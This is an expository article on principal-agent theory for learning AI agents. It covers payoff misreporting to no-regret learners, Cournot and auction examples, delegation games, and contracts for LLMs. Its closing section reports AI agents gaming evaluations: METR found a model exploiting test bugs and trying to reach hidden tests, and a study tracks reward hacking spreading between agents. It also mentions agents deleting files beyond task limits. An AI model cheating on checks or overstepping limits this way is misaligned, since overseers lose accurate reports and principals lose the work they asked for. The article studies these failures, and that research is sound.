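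The game is called manipulation-free if honest reports are a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, meaning that no principal gains by lying while the others are honest.

Their smallest example has two players, here Alice and Bob. The following payoffs reproduce its results, with Alice's first in each cell:

| | Bob's agent plays left | Bob's agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
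| Alice's agent plays bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is worth 1 more to Alice than top, whatever Bob's agent does. If both principals are honest, her agent learns to play bottom and Bob's agent learns to reply with left. Alice gets 2, and her agent has no regret.

Alice would much rather have Bob's agent play right. If her agent plays top a share $p$ of the time and Bob's plays left a share $q$ of the time, independently of each other, her true payoff is

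$$4 - p - 2q$$

so it is worth playing top now and then if this makes Bob's agent play left less often. An honest agent never finds this out, because it treats Bob's moves as given.

Suppose Alice tells her agent that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. Her agent now prefers top when Bob's agent plays left, and bottom when it plays right. Bob's agent prefers right against top and left against bottom, so neither can settle on one action. Their average play converges to the only equilibrium of the reported game, where each agent is indifferent:

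$$5q + 3(1-q) = 2q + 4(1-q), \qquad 3p + 2(1-p) = 4p + (1-p)$$

This gives $q = 1/4$ and $p = 1/2$, and Alice's true payoff rises to $4 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 3$. Always playing bottom against the same moves would have earned 3.5, so her agent's regret, measured by her true payoffs, grows linearly, by 0.5 per round. This agent still serves her better than the one without linear regret.

A small lie would have hurt her. If she reports a value $c$ above 2 for top-left, then $q = 1/(c-1)$ and her payoff is $3.5 - 2/(c-1)$, which is more than she gets by reporting honestly only when $c$ is above 7/3. With $c = 2.2$, for example, she gets about 1.83. As $c$ grows, her payoff approaches 3.5. This is her Stackelberg value, because openly committing to play top half the time is just enough to make right a best reply for Bob's agent.

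Bob can lie too. If he reports a value of slightly less than 4 for top-left, instead of 3, Alice's agent ends up playing top nearly all the time. Once she has exaggerated enough, their payoffs approach 3 for her and 4 for him. Kolumbus and Nisan note that both then do better than if they had reported honestly.

They prove that this incentive exists in a whole class of two-player games. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting actions that are strictly worse than some other strategy leaves a single action for each player. The theorem has two further conditions:

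- Some player would earn more by committing to a single action first than she earns in the honest equilibrium.
- She can report a wide enough range of payoffs to her agent.

Under these conditions the game is not manipulation-free, because a principal can report payoffs that make the action she would commit to look best whatever her opponent does. Her agent then learns to always play that action, and an honest opponent's agent learns to reply to it. For example, Alice could get 3 by reporting payoffs that make top look better than bottom against both of Bob's actions.

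The theorem covers games whose only coarse correlated equilibrium is the honest one, so learning would have led there. It doesn't imply that lying helps in every game. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, an honest opponent's no-regret agent limits Alice in the long run to the amount she could have guaranteed herself. Her honest agent already secures that amount, so she can't gain by lying.

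In some games, a principal can gain by lying to her own agent about her goal, even though the agent pursues the reported goal faithfully and reaches the equilibrium that theory predicts. She gains because her report also changes what the other agents learn. Honesty with one's own agent is therefore the best policy only in certain games, and anyone who relies on it has to show that their game is one of them.

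### Two firms that understate their costs

Alice and Bob both gained from lying, but principals can also make themselves worse off by lying. Kolumbus and Nisan show this with Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Two firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, and each unit costs 1/2 to produce for either firm.

Each firm reports a unit cost $x_i$ to its agent. Earlier work showed that the average play of no-regret learners converges to the Nash equilibrium of this kind of game. If both firms produce anything, firm 1's quantity is

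$$q_1 = \frac{1 + x_2 - 2x_1}{3}$$

and firm 2's follows by swapping the labels. Profits depend on the true cost, so firm 1 earns $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2 - \tfrac12)$. Four pairs of reports give:

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |
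| 5/8 and 5/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

When firm 1 alone reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more than it should at the true cost. But firm 2's agent learns to produce less in response, so firm 1 gains overall. Its profit of 1/32 is what it would earn by committing to a quantity first. If firm 2 reports honestly, any report between 1/4 and 1/2 earns firm 1 more than reporting its true cost would.

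Firm 2 has the same incentive. The best reply to a reported cost $x_2$ is $x_1 = (2 - x_2)/4$, so both firms report 2/5 in equilibrium. Each earns 28% less than if both had reported honestly. If one firm alone switched to reporting its true cost, its profit would fall further, to about 1/56. Both firms would earn more if they both overstated their costs at 5/8, but each could then gain by reporting a lower cost.

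When costs are unequal, the higher-cost firm can be driven out of the market. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.35 and firm 2's is 0.6. If both report honestly, both produce, and firm 1 earns 0.09. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan derive for such cases, firm 1 reports 0.2, firm 2's agent stops producing, and firm 1's profit rises to 0.1. Honesty is stable if firm 2's true cost is so high that it would have stayed out anyway.

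In this model, the problem doesn't fade in larger markets, even though each agent has less influence there. With ten firms that all have a cost of 1/2, an honest firm among honest rivals earns about 0.0021. By reporting a cost of 0.275, it would earn 0.00625, about three times as much, because the other nine agents would produce less in response.

### Auctions where honesty stops paying

When people bid for themselves in a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and can gain by bidding less. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan found that this can reverse when learning agents bid on people's behalf, so that users can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents in a second-price auction but not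 in a first-price one.

In a simulated repeated second-price auction, two multiplicative-weights agents bid against each other, one with a reported value of 1 and the other with 0.5. After a short initial phase, the first agent always won. It would have paid 0.5 if the second agent had bid its reported value, but it paid about 0.27 on average. Once the second agent always loses, all its losing bids earn zero, so it has no reason to raise them to 0.5. The first agent has no reason to change its bids either, because it pays the same price with any bid above its rival's.

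Suppose a principal values the item at 0.4 and her rival values it at 0.5. If she reports her true value, her agent loses and she gets nothing. If she reports a value of 1, her agent always wins at an average price of about 0.27, and she gains about 0.13 per auction.

In a first-price auction, the same lie would make her win at about 0.5 and lose 0.1 per auction. A losing agent can win by raising its bid slightly, which pushes the price up to about the lower of the two reported values. The principals in effect face a second-price auction, so honest reports are best for them in the long run. The proof assumes that play converges and that the agents are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose actions that have done clearly worse so far. Based on simulations, Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the result holds for agents using multiplicative weights even without assuming convergence.

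The result for second-price auctions depends on how the agents learn. Earlier work cited by Kolumbus and Nisan showed that agents do learn to bid their values if they all start with a long enough phase of random bidding. A platform that supplies the agents could build in this phase, but a principal who brings her own agent can't count on her rivals' agents to include it.

Another remedy is to change the auction. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proves that, in a suitable auction, learning agents come to bid their reported values with high probability after enough rounds, whatever the other reports are. A principal then does best by reporting its value honestly, up to an error that vanishes over time. An agent that always loses learns nothing about which bids are worth making, so randomness can help by letting it win occasionally at varying prices. This remedy depends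 on the auction's designer, who may not want to adopt it.

In an advertising auction, the advertisers' reports also affect the auctioneer's revenue. Kolumbus and Nisan calculate this effect for an auction with two slots, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one and each bidder pays its own bid per click. When two advertisers who value clicks equally report honestly, the auctioneer keeps 31% of the total value. When they choose their reports strategically, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates somewhat, and the auctioneer's share falls to 11%. This happens even if the agents aren't designed to collude and the advertisers never talk to each other. The formulas behind these figures closely match simulations but haven't been fully proved.

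### Agents that model each other or commit

Kolumbus and Nisan describe no-regret learners as lacking a "theory of mind", because each follows its own rule and never tries to reward or punish another agent. A principal who lies to her agent does the reasoning about other agents that it doesn't do. An obvious remedy is to tell the agent the truth and let it do that reasoning itself.

Against an ordinary learner, an agent that knew Alice's true payoffs and understood how Bob's agent learns could play top slightly more than half the time and earn her nearly 3.5. The equivalent agent for firm 1 would produce 1/4 and earn 1/32. Neither principal would then have any reason to lie. The agent could also do the lying itself, by training a simpler learner inside it on a reward that differs from the true one. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that reinforcement learning researchers have long known that such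 rewards can improve results.

This strategy works less well when both sides use it. If both firms' agents choose the best internal report, each reports 2/5 and each firm earns 1/50, just as when the principals lied. If both agents irrevocably commit to producing 1/4, the price falls to 1/2 and neither firm earns anything. Better agents would restore honesty between each principal and her own agent, but the principals could still end up worse off than if both agents were naive.

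Agents that remember and respond to each other's choices can earn more for their principals. Suppose each firm's agent produces 1/8 per round until either agent deviates, and then produces 1/6 forever. An agent that deviates gains at most 1/256 in that round and loses 1/288 in every later round, so deviating is unprofitable if agents weight each round's profit at least 53% as much as the previous round's. Each principal then earns 1/32 per round, but buyers pay 3/4 instead of 2/3. Competition authorities would call the same arrangement between people a cartel.

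But many other arrangements are stable too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article on agents that learn to influence how others learn, explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players know how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. If they expect to meet again, there are several equilibria, including some in which both always cooperate. An agent that models its rival well still has to end up in the same equilibrium as the rival, and their principals may prefer different ones.

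Modelling the other agents therefore removes a principal's reason to lie to its own agent only in the narrow case where one agent is sophisticated and the rest adapt to it. In general, the problem becomes one of bargaining instead of honesty. Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem doesn't settle what a principal should tell a language model that negotiates from written instructions, because such a model needn't be a no-regret learner.

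### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

Since a principal can do badly with a perfectly loyal agent, it helps to separate the losses her own agent causes from those that arise between agents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, do this for games in which each principal leaves every decision to one agent. The agents' payoffs may differ from their principals'. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, and a cooperation failure when the agents do badly together. Either kind can come from differing preferences or from a lack of capability, which makes four measures:

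| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How close does the agent come to its best reply to the others? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the agents' preferences to each other's? | How much of the gap between selfish play and the best joint result do they close? |

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both pick the same route, congestion lowers the value to each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

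Suppose each passenger and their car have the same preferences. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4. This loss of 1 is a failure of cooperative capability. The remaining gap between 4 and the 6 from an empty motorway comes from the cars' conflicting preferences, because they can't both have the motorway to themselves.

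A control failure is different because the car acts against its passenger's wishes. Suppose the first passenger prefers the scenery, so the beach road is worth 6 to her and the motorway 2. Congestion lowers payoffs by the same amount as before. If her car takes the crowded motorway anyway, she gets −1 and the other passenger gets 3. If it followed her wishes and took the beach road, both would get 6 without the cars having to coordinate.

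Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can suffer an almost total loss even with perfect control of their agents. In one prisoner's dilemma that shows this, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 1.01 and the victim gets −0.01. Two loyal and individually rational agents betray each other, so each principal gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 98% of the range between the best and worst payoffs in the game.

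Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they have nearly the same interests. Yet each gains by naming a number just below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

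The main theorem adds up the sources of loss. Let $\hat w$ be the principals' average payoff and $\hat w_\star$ the highest average they could have had. For the agents, let $w_\star$ be the best average payoff, $w_0$ the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ the worst average that can result once their individual mistakes are allowed for. Then

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \ \le\ \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i(1 - IA^i) + r^*\left[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\right] + R$$

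$IA^i$ is agent $i$'s alignment with its principal, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones, and $\hat m^i$ measures how much is at stake for that principal. $CC$ is the agents' cooperative capability. $K$ depends on how one measures differences in preferences, and $r^*$ converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale.

For the two cars with loyal preferences, the first term and the loss from individual mistakes are both zero. Selfish play gives an average of 3 and the best joint result is 4, so with $CC = 0$ the bound is 1, which is exactly the passengers' loss. In other games the bound can be much looser. Individual mistakes also matter more than they would for an agent acting alone. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, arbitrarily small mistakes by each agent can compound until everyone's payoff is close to the minimum.

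The remainder $R$ arises because agents may weigh the principals differently than the principals' own payoffs do. It disappears if every agent scales its principal's stakes by the same factor. Unequal factors can reward a principal for exaggerating. Suppose the two cars cooperate perfectly by maximising the sum of the payoffs that their passengers report. If the first passenger multiplies all her numbers by ten, sending only her car onto the motorway scores $60 + 2 = 62$, while sending only the other car scores $20 + 6 = 26$. She gets the empty motorway every day and averages 6 instead of 4. Her car still counts as perfectly aligned with her, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves her preferences unchanged. Making agents better at cooperating can therefore give principals a new reason to exaggerate.

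Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. As they acknowledge, it is sufficient only with the condition on scaling. Calling it necessary is too strong if that means every departure from alignment hurts. A principal who gives up alignment loses the guarantee of a good outcome but can still end up better off. Alice's agent became less aligned with her when she raised one payoff from 1 to 5, and both she and Bob gained.

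Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games with about ten possible outcomes each, varying one of the four measures while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Welfare also rose with each measure in games with up to a thousand outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

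In a real market, an observer would have to estimate the agents' alignment and capability from their behavior. In tests on a hundred random games, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who only sees the agents act together can't tell how well each would do alone, and even the best outcome observed may fall short of what they could have achieved.

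## What can a principal secure from a learning agent with interests of its own?

A principal may have to work with an agent that doesn't share her goal. It may belong to another company, or its training may have left it with aims that she can't correct. She can still try to give it an incentive to serve her, for example by paying it for good results.

Theorems about learning agents with their own interests usually compare the principal's result with the Stackelberg value $U^*$, the most she could earn by committing to a policy that the agent understands and responds to in its own interest. $U^*$ can be far less than an aligned agent would deliver. Suppose she pays another firm's agent to look for a fault in her software, and finding it is worth 1 to her. A thorough search always finds the fault but costs the agent 0.6 in computing time. A quick look costs nothing and finds it one time in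 five. She sees only whether the agent found the fault, and she can't fine it for failing.

If the principal pays $w$ for a success, the agent earns $w - 0.6$ from a thorough search and $0.2w$ from a quick look. It therefore searches thoroughly only if $w$ is at least 0.75, which leaves her at most 0.25. If she pays nothing, she gets 0.2, so $U^*$ is 0.25.

An aligned agent would search thoroughly without payment. The principal would keep 0.4 even if she covered its computing costs, and the full 1 if somebody else did. If a thorough search cost 0.65, she would have to pay a self-interested agent about 0.81 for it. She would then do better to pay nothing and accept quick looks, although thorough searches would still create more value.

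### How close to the Stackelberg value?

The definition of $U^*$ assumes an agent that knows the principal's policy and responds perfectly. Lin and Chen replace it with an agent that learns from experience over $T$ rounds. If its total regret is at most $\text{Reg}(T)$, they prove that the principal can secure an average payoff of

$$U^* - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}}\right)$$

The principal can do this with one fixed policy. She needs to know the bound on the agent's regret, but not the algorithm the agent uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that for each of the agent's actions, she has a policy that would make that action clearly the best one for the agent.

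The fault search shows where the square root comes from. Write $\delta$ for the agent's average regret, $\text{Reg}(T)/T$. If the principal pays exactly 0.75, the agent is indifferent and can take quick looks forever without regret. So she adds a margin $m$. Each quick look now costs the agent $0.8m$, and it can afford them in at most a share $\delta/(0.8m)$ of rounds. Her total shortfall is then at most

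$$m + \frac{0.25\,\delta}{m} - \delta$$

A large margin wastes money, and a small one allows many quick looks. The best choice is $m = \sqrt{\delta}/2$, which makes the shortfall $\sqrt{\delta} - \delta$.

Many learning algorithms have regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. In that case $\sqrt{\delta}$ equals $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 at ten thousand rounds and 0.01 at a hundred million. Over ten thousand rounds, the principal would pay 0.80 per success, the agent might take quick looks a quarter of the time, and she could count on only 0.16, which is less than she would get by paying nothing. With this guarantee, an incentive contract beats paying nothing only if the relationship lasts about 130,000 rounds. Lin and Chen show that in some problems no strategy of the principal's can guarantee a faster rate, so the square root isn't an artefact of their proof.

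They also assume that the principal knows her own payoffs. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies a principal who has to learn her payoffs while the agent learns its own. In each round she offers payments for particular options, and the agent picks the option with the highest sum of payment and estimated reward. If the agent estimates a reward of 0.7 for one option and 0.4 for another, she has to pay just over 0.3 to get it to try the second. She can't see these estimates, and they shift as the agent learns, so she has to keep searching for the smallest payment that works.

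The principal's regret, measured against the best payment in each round, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent also explores at random occasionally, the bound becomes $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{11/12}$ in earlier work on a simpler agent. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on her average regret per round over a million rounds is 0.01, down from 0.32.

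### Can she get more than the Stackelberg value?

Whether a principal can do better than $U^*$ by changing her policy over time depends on the agent's swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret. Suppose a courier robot can cross a river by bridge, ferry or tunnel. The bridge is open for the first 50 days, the ferry runs for the next 50, and the tunnel is always closed. The robot takes the bridge for 50 days and then tries the tunnel for 50, so it makes 50 deliveries. It has no ordinary regret, because always taking the bridge or always taking the ferry would also have given 50. But if it had taken the ferry every time it chose the tunnel, it would have made 100 deliveries, so its swap regret is 50.

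In general, let $v(x_t, a_t)$ be the agent's payoff when the principal chooses $x_t$ and the agent chooses $a_t$. Swap regret is the most it could have gained from a rule $d$ that replaces each action with another:

$$\text{SReg}(T) = \max_d\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v(x_t, d(a_t)) - v(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one. If the principal sends signals, the replacement can also depend on the signal under both measures.

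Against an agent with low swap regret, Lin and Chen prove that the principal can't average more than

$$U^* + O\left(\frac{\text{SReg}(T)}{T}\right)$$

even if she knows its algorithm and adjusts her policy every round. Their proof treats the agent's own choice as an extra signal from the principal. Low swap regret means that the agent could hardly have improved on its choices given that signal, so it behaves almost like an agent that responds perfectly to some fixed policy.

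This bound has no square root because the principal's gain from the agent's mistakes is limited in proportion to what the agent loses. To gain from mistakes in the fault search, she has to pay the agent slightly too little and hope it still searches thoroughly. The agent loses 0.8 for each unit she saves, so an average regret of $\delta$ lets her gain at most $1.25\delta$. But in a share $\sqrt{\delta}$ of rounds, the agent can make a mistake that lowers its own payoff by only about $\sqrt{\delta}$ and hers by a large fixed amount, so her average loss can be of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. With swap regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over ten thousand rounds, $\delta$ is 0.01, and she can gain at most 0.0125 per round but might fall short by 0.09.

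Cruder learners can be exploited for much more. In Lin and Chen's example, the world is in state A or B with equal probability. The principal sees the state and sends a signal, and the agent then picks L, M or R. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(Their printed table has −2 for her payoff from M in state A. That would cancel her gain, and their calculation uses 0.)

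An agent that understood the principal's signals would pick M whenever B was more likely, which would give her 0. When B isn't more likely, no action earns her more than 0 on average, so $U^*$ is 0.

Now suppose the agent picks whichever action has the best past total for the signal it receives. For 2,000 rounds, the principal sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and the agent learns to respond with L to signal 1 and M to signal 2. She then swaps the signals for another 2,000 rounds. After signal 1, L's total falls from 100 to zero within 100 rounds. M's total is still far below zero, so the agent switches to R for the remaining 900 rounds with that signal, earning the principal 2 each time. After signal 2, M starts with a lead of 1,000 and stays ahead until the end, so the agent keeps choosing it. The principal earns 1,800 in total, or 0.45 per round.

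The agent has no ordinary regret, because no fixed answer to either signal would have earned more than the 0 it got. Its swap regret is 900, because M would have been right each time the agent chose R. Multiplicative weights and other mean-based learners have the same weakness. If the agent has private information, such as what an item is worth to it, earlier work that Lin and Chen cite shows that a principal can sometimes do much better than $U^*$ even when the agent's swap regret is low.

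### An agent that does no harm for nothing

At a payment of exactly 0.75, the agent in the fault search gains nothing by taking quick looks, but the principal loses 0.2 each time it takes one. Textbook models assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. That assumption is harder to justify when the agent is only nearly indifferent, because it would be giving up small gains for her benefit.

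Near-ties are hard to avoid when conditions keep changing and the principal and agent have no shared beliefs about them. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) proposed that the principal forecast conditions in every round and choose her policy as if the forecast were right. Because forecasts are never exact, they added an assumption they called alignment: if two actions differ little for the agent, they must also differ little for the principal, however likely each condition is.

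Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, adapt this to what a particular learner actually does. The principal recommends an action $r_t$ each round, and the agent takes $a_t$. If $u_t$ is her payoff, they assume that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(r_t) - u_t(a_t)\right] \le M\cdot\text{Gap} + \text{a term that tends to zero}$$

where $M$ is a constant. The gap is how much better the agent could do with a rule based on its own choices as well as her policy and recommendation, compared with the best rule based on her policy and recommendation alone. It is large only if the agent's choices reflect useful knowledge that her messages lack. So the agent may depart from her advice to benefit itself, even at her expense, but it may not keep harming her for no benefit. Such an agent can be thoroughly selfish, so "alignment" here means far less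 than aiming at her true reward.

The proof needs the alignment assumption to get from the agent's payoff to the principal's. Low swap regret means that the agent's choices leave little room for improvement. A second assumption, that the agent has no secret information, means that it can't do much better than the best rule based on the principal's messages. Together, these conditions keep the agent's payoff close to the rule's. But they would allow an agent to ruin the principal as long as its own payoff didn't suffer. With the alignment assumption, if the agent's payoff is close to the rule's, the principal's loss is limited too.

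A learner that breaks ties at random would violate the inequality. At a payment of 0.75, if the agent took quick looks half the time, the principal would lose 0.1 per round while the gap was zero, so no value of $M$ would work. A learner with a slight preference for saving computing time, or one that disliked the principal, would also violate it. The assumption about secret information matters too. Collina and colleagues construct an agent that knows what conditions are coming and has two ways to earn the same amount, one of them better for the principal. By choosing between them according to the principal's policy, the agent can make her regret not having used a different policy.

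Sometimes the principal can avoid the alignment assumption by choosing a policy without harmful near-ties, as she does when she pays 0.80 instead of 0.75. Collina and colleagues show how to do this for contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds, and for persuasion when there are only two possible states. For persuasion, her average regret shrinks as $T^{-1/10}$, so reaching 0.1 takes ten billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also give a contract problem with two policies and two actions in which no nearly optimal policy avoids such near-ties.

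### Paying a language model by results

Providers often charge for language models by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. An agent paid this way has a reason to be long-winded, or to switch secretly to a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a contract that pays for accuracy instead. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens $x$, and it receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result. Its payoff is

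$$\alpha M\left(1 - e^{-k(x-b)}\right) - cx$$

where $M$ is the model's highest possible accuracy, $k$ is how fast accuracy approaches it, $b$ is the number of tokens spent before any answers appear, and $c$ is the cost per token. Setting the marginal gain equal to the cost gives $x = b + \frac{1}{k}\ln(\alpha Mk/c)$. A bigger share therefore buys more tokens, and above some threshold it can also make the more expensive model worthwhile.

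Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open-weight models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. They then trained a simple learning algorithm to choose the model and token budget for 2,000 rounds, with a random share in each round. These are the predicted and learned shares at which it switched to the more capable model:

| Models | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
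|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |

The learned values are within 16% of the predictions, but an error of that size can substantially reduce what the principal keeps. For the Llama models on MATH, the fitted curves imply that she should offer just over the predicted threshold of 0.367. The agent would then use the larger model and answer about 70% of the problems correctly, and she would keep the equivalent of 45 percentage points. But the trained agent doesn't switch to the larger model until the offer reaches about 0.41. If she offered 0.37, it would stay with the smaller model, accuracy would be at most about 47%, and she would keep about 30 points. At the threshold, the two models are worth almost the same to the agent,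 so this is the same kind of near-tie as in the fault search.

Even if the agent switched exactly as predicted, the principal would get only 45 points. The same curves imply that an aligned agent would use about 800 tokens per problem instead of 590 and leave her about 62 points after costs.

Sreenivas and Larson also had a principal learn which share to offer, and it settled close to the theoretical optimum. But the agent had already finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both adapt at once. The researchers set the token costs themselves, mostly at levels where switching would occur, and every problem had a known right answer that took no effort to check. When a much stronger language model made the agent's decisions, its choice of model broadly matched the theory, but its token budget didn't.

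### Consulting several misaligned agents

A user who can't find an aligned agent may do nearly as well by consulting several misaligned ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who asks AI systems about treatments. Each system favours both the patient's recovery and its sponsor's drug. A system advising the doctor alone could withhold evidence against its sponsor's drug, but it may gain nothing by doing so when a competitor is also advising.

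Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs $U_i$ comes close to the user's payoff $u$ for every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The weights add up to 1, and $c$ is any constant. Suppose there are two drugs, and each system adds 0.2 to the value of its own sponsor's drug. The average then adds 0.1 to both drugs, and the constant removes this, so $\varepsilon$ is zero even though neither system is aligned.

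The providers first commit to how their systems will converse, which amounts to releasing a fixed model, and the user then responds as well as she can. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, she gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a single aligned system would have given her. Any provider could switch to the conversation an aligned system would have, but in equilibrium none gains by doing so, and the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise. Since that average is always within $\varepsilon$ of her payoff, hers couldn't rise by more than $2\varepsilon$.

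This argument works only if the outcome is the same no matter which provider switches. That holds if an aligned system could tell her exactly which action is best, because she would then take that action no matter which system recommended it. The model also assumes that all the systems have the same information and that she knows how each one converses.

A second version applies when a system can only give the user approximate values for her options. It assumes that she reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness, following the noisy-choice formula. The estimates must be very accurate. With ten options, she can keep the loss from her own randomness to 0.05 by choosing quite precisely, but then an error of 0.001 in her estimates can raise the guaranteed limit on her loss by another 0.20. In a third version, the user tests all the systems and signs up with the one that serves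 her best. This version needs no assumptions about who knows what, but it still needs the condition on the weighted average.

Collina and colleagues tested that condition on data. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 scenarios. The best weighted average of the rephrased prompts' judgements matched the original's much more closely than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion surveys. But the rephrased prompts are a favourable test, because errors from rewording tend to point in different directions, whereas companies may share a bias.

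A shared bias can hurt the doctor if there is also a cheap generic drug whose maker sponsors neither system. The average then overrates both branded drugs by 0.1 relative to the generic, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.05, and the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of up to 0.1 for the doctor. More systems with the same kinds of sponsor wouldn't help, but one that favoured the generic could. The theorem also covers only providers that change course one at a time, so it doesn't protect the doctor if the two companies agree to withhold the same evidence.

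## Where do current AI agents fall short in practice?

Most AI agents that companies sell in 2026 are language models that use tools, write code and work for hours without supervision. When one fails its principal, outsiders can usually see what it did but not why, and the same bad result can come from different broken assumptions.

A coding agent may deliver a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The reward may have counted only passed tests, training may have instilled the wrong goal despite a correct reward, or the agent may have lacked the ability. An agent can also write a perfect program but delete a colleague's files in the process, which breaks a limit on the task. In the theorems, such limits are part of the true reward, but developers often test separately whether agents respect them.

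### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated too often for a clear result. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model tried to access hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software.

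The result depends on how the evaluators score those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators drop the four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In those three cases, 20 hours is beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it, and well within it, respectively. In METR's data, discarding the cheating runs left none for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval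 in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR warns that none of the three numbers reliably measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

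The 11.3-hour estimate is the most relevant of the three for a principal, because a cheating run doesn't give her the work she asked for. It may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate the estimate.

A flaw in METR's scoring let the model cheat, but METR wasn't training the model, so the tendency to cheat must have come from somewhere else. The most likely source is a goal acquired in training, perhaps because earlier rewards had reinforced similar tricks. The measurement can't establish what happened in training, and METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

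### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how one agent's cheating affects others. Cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

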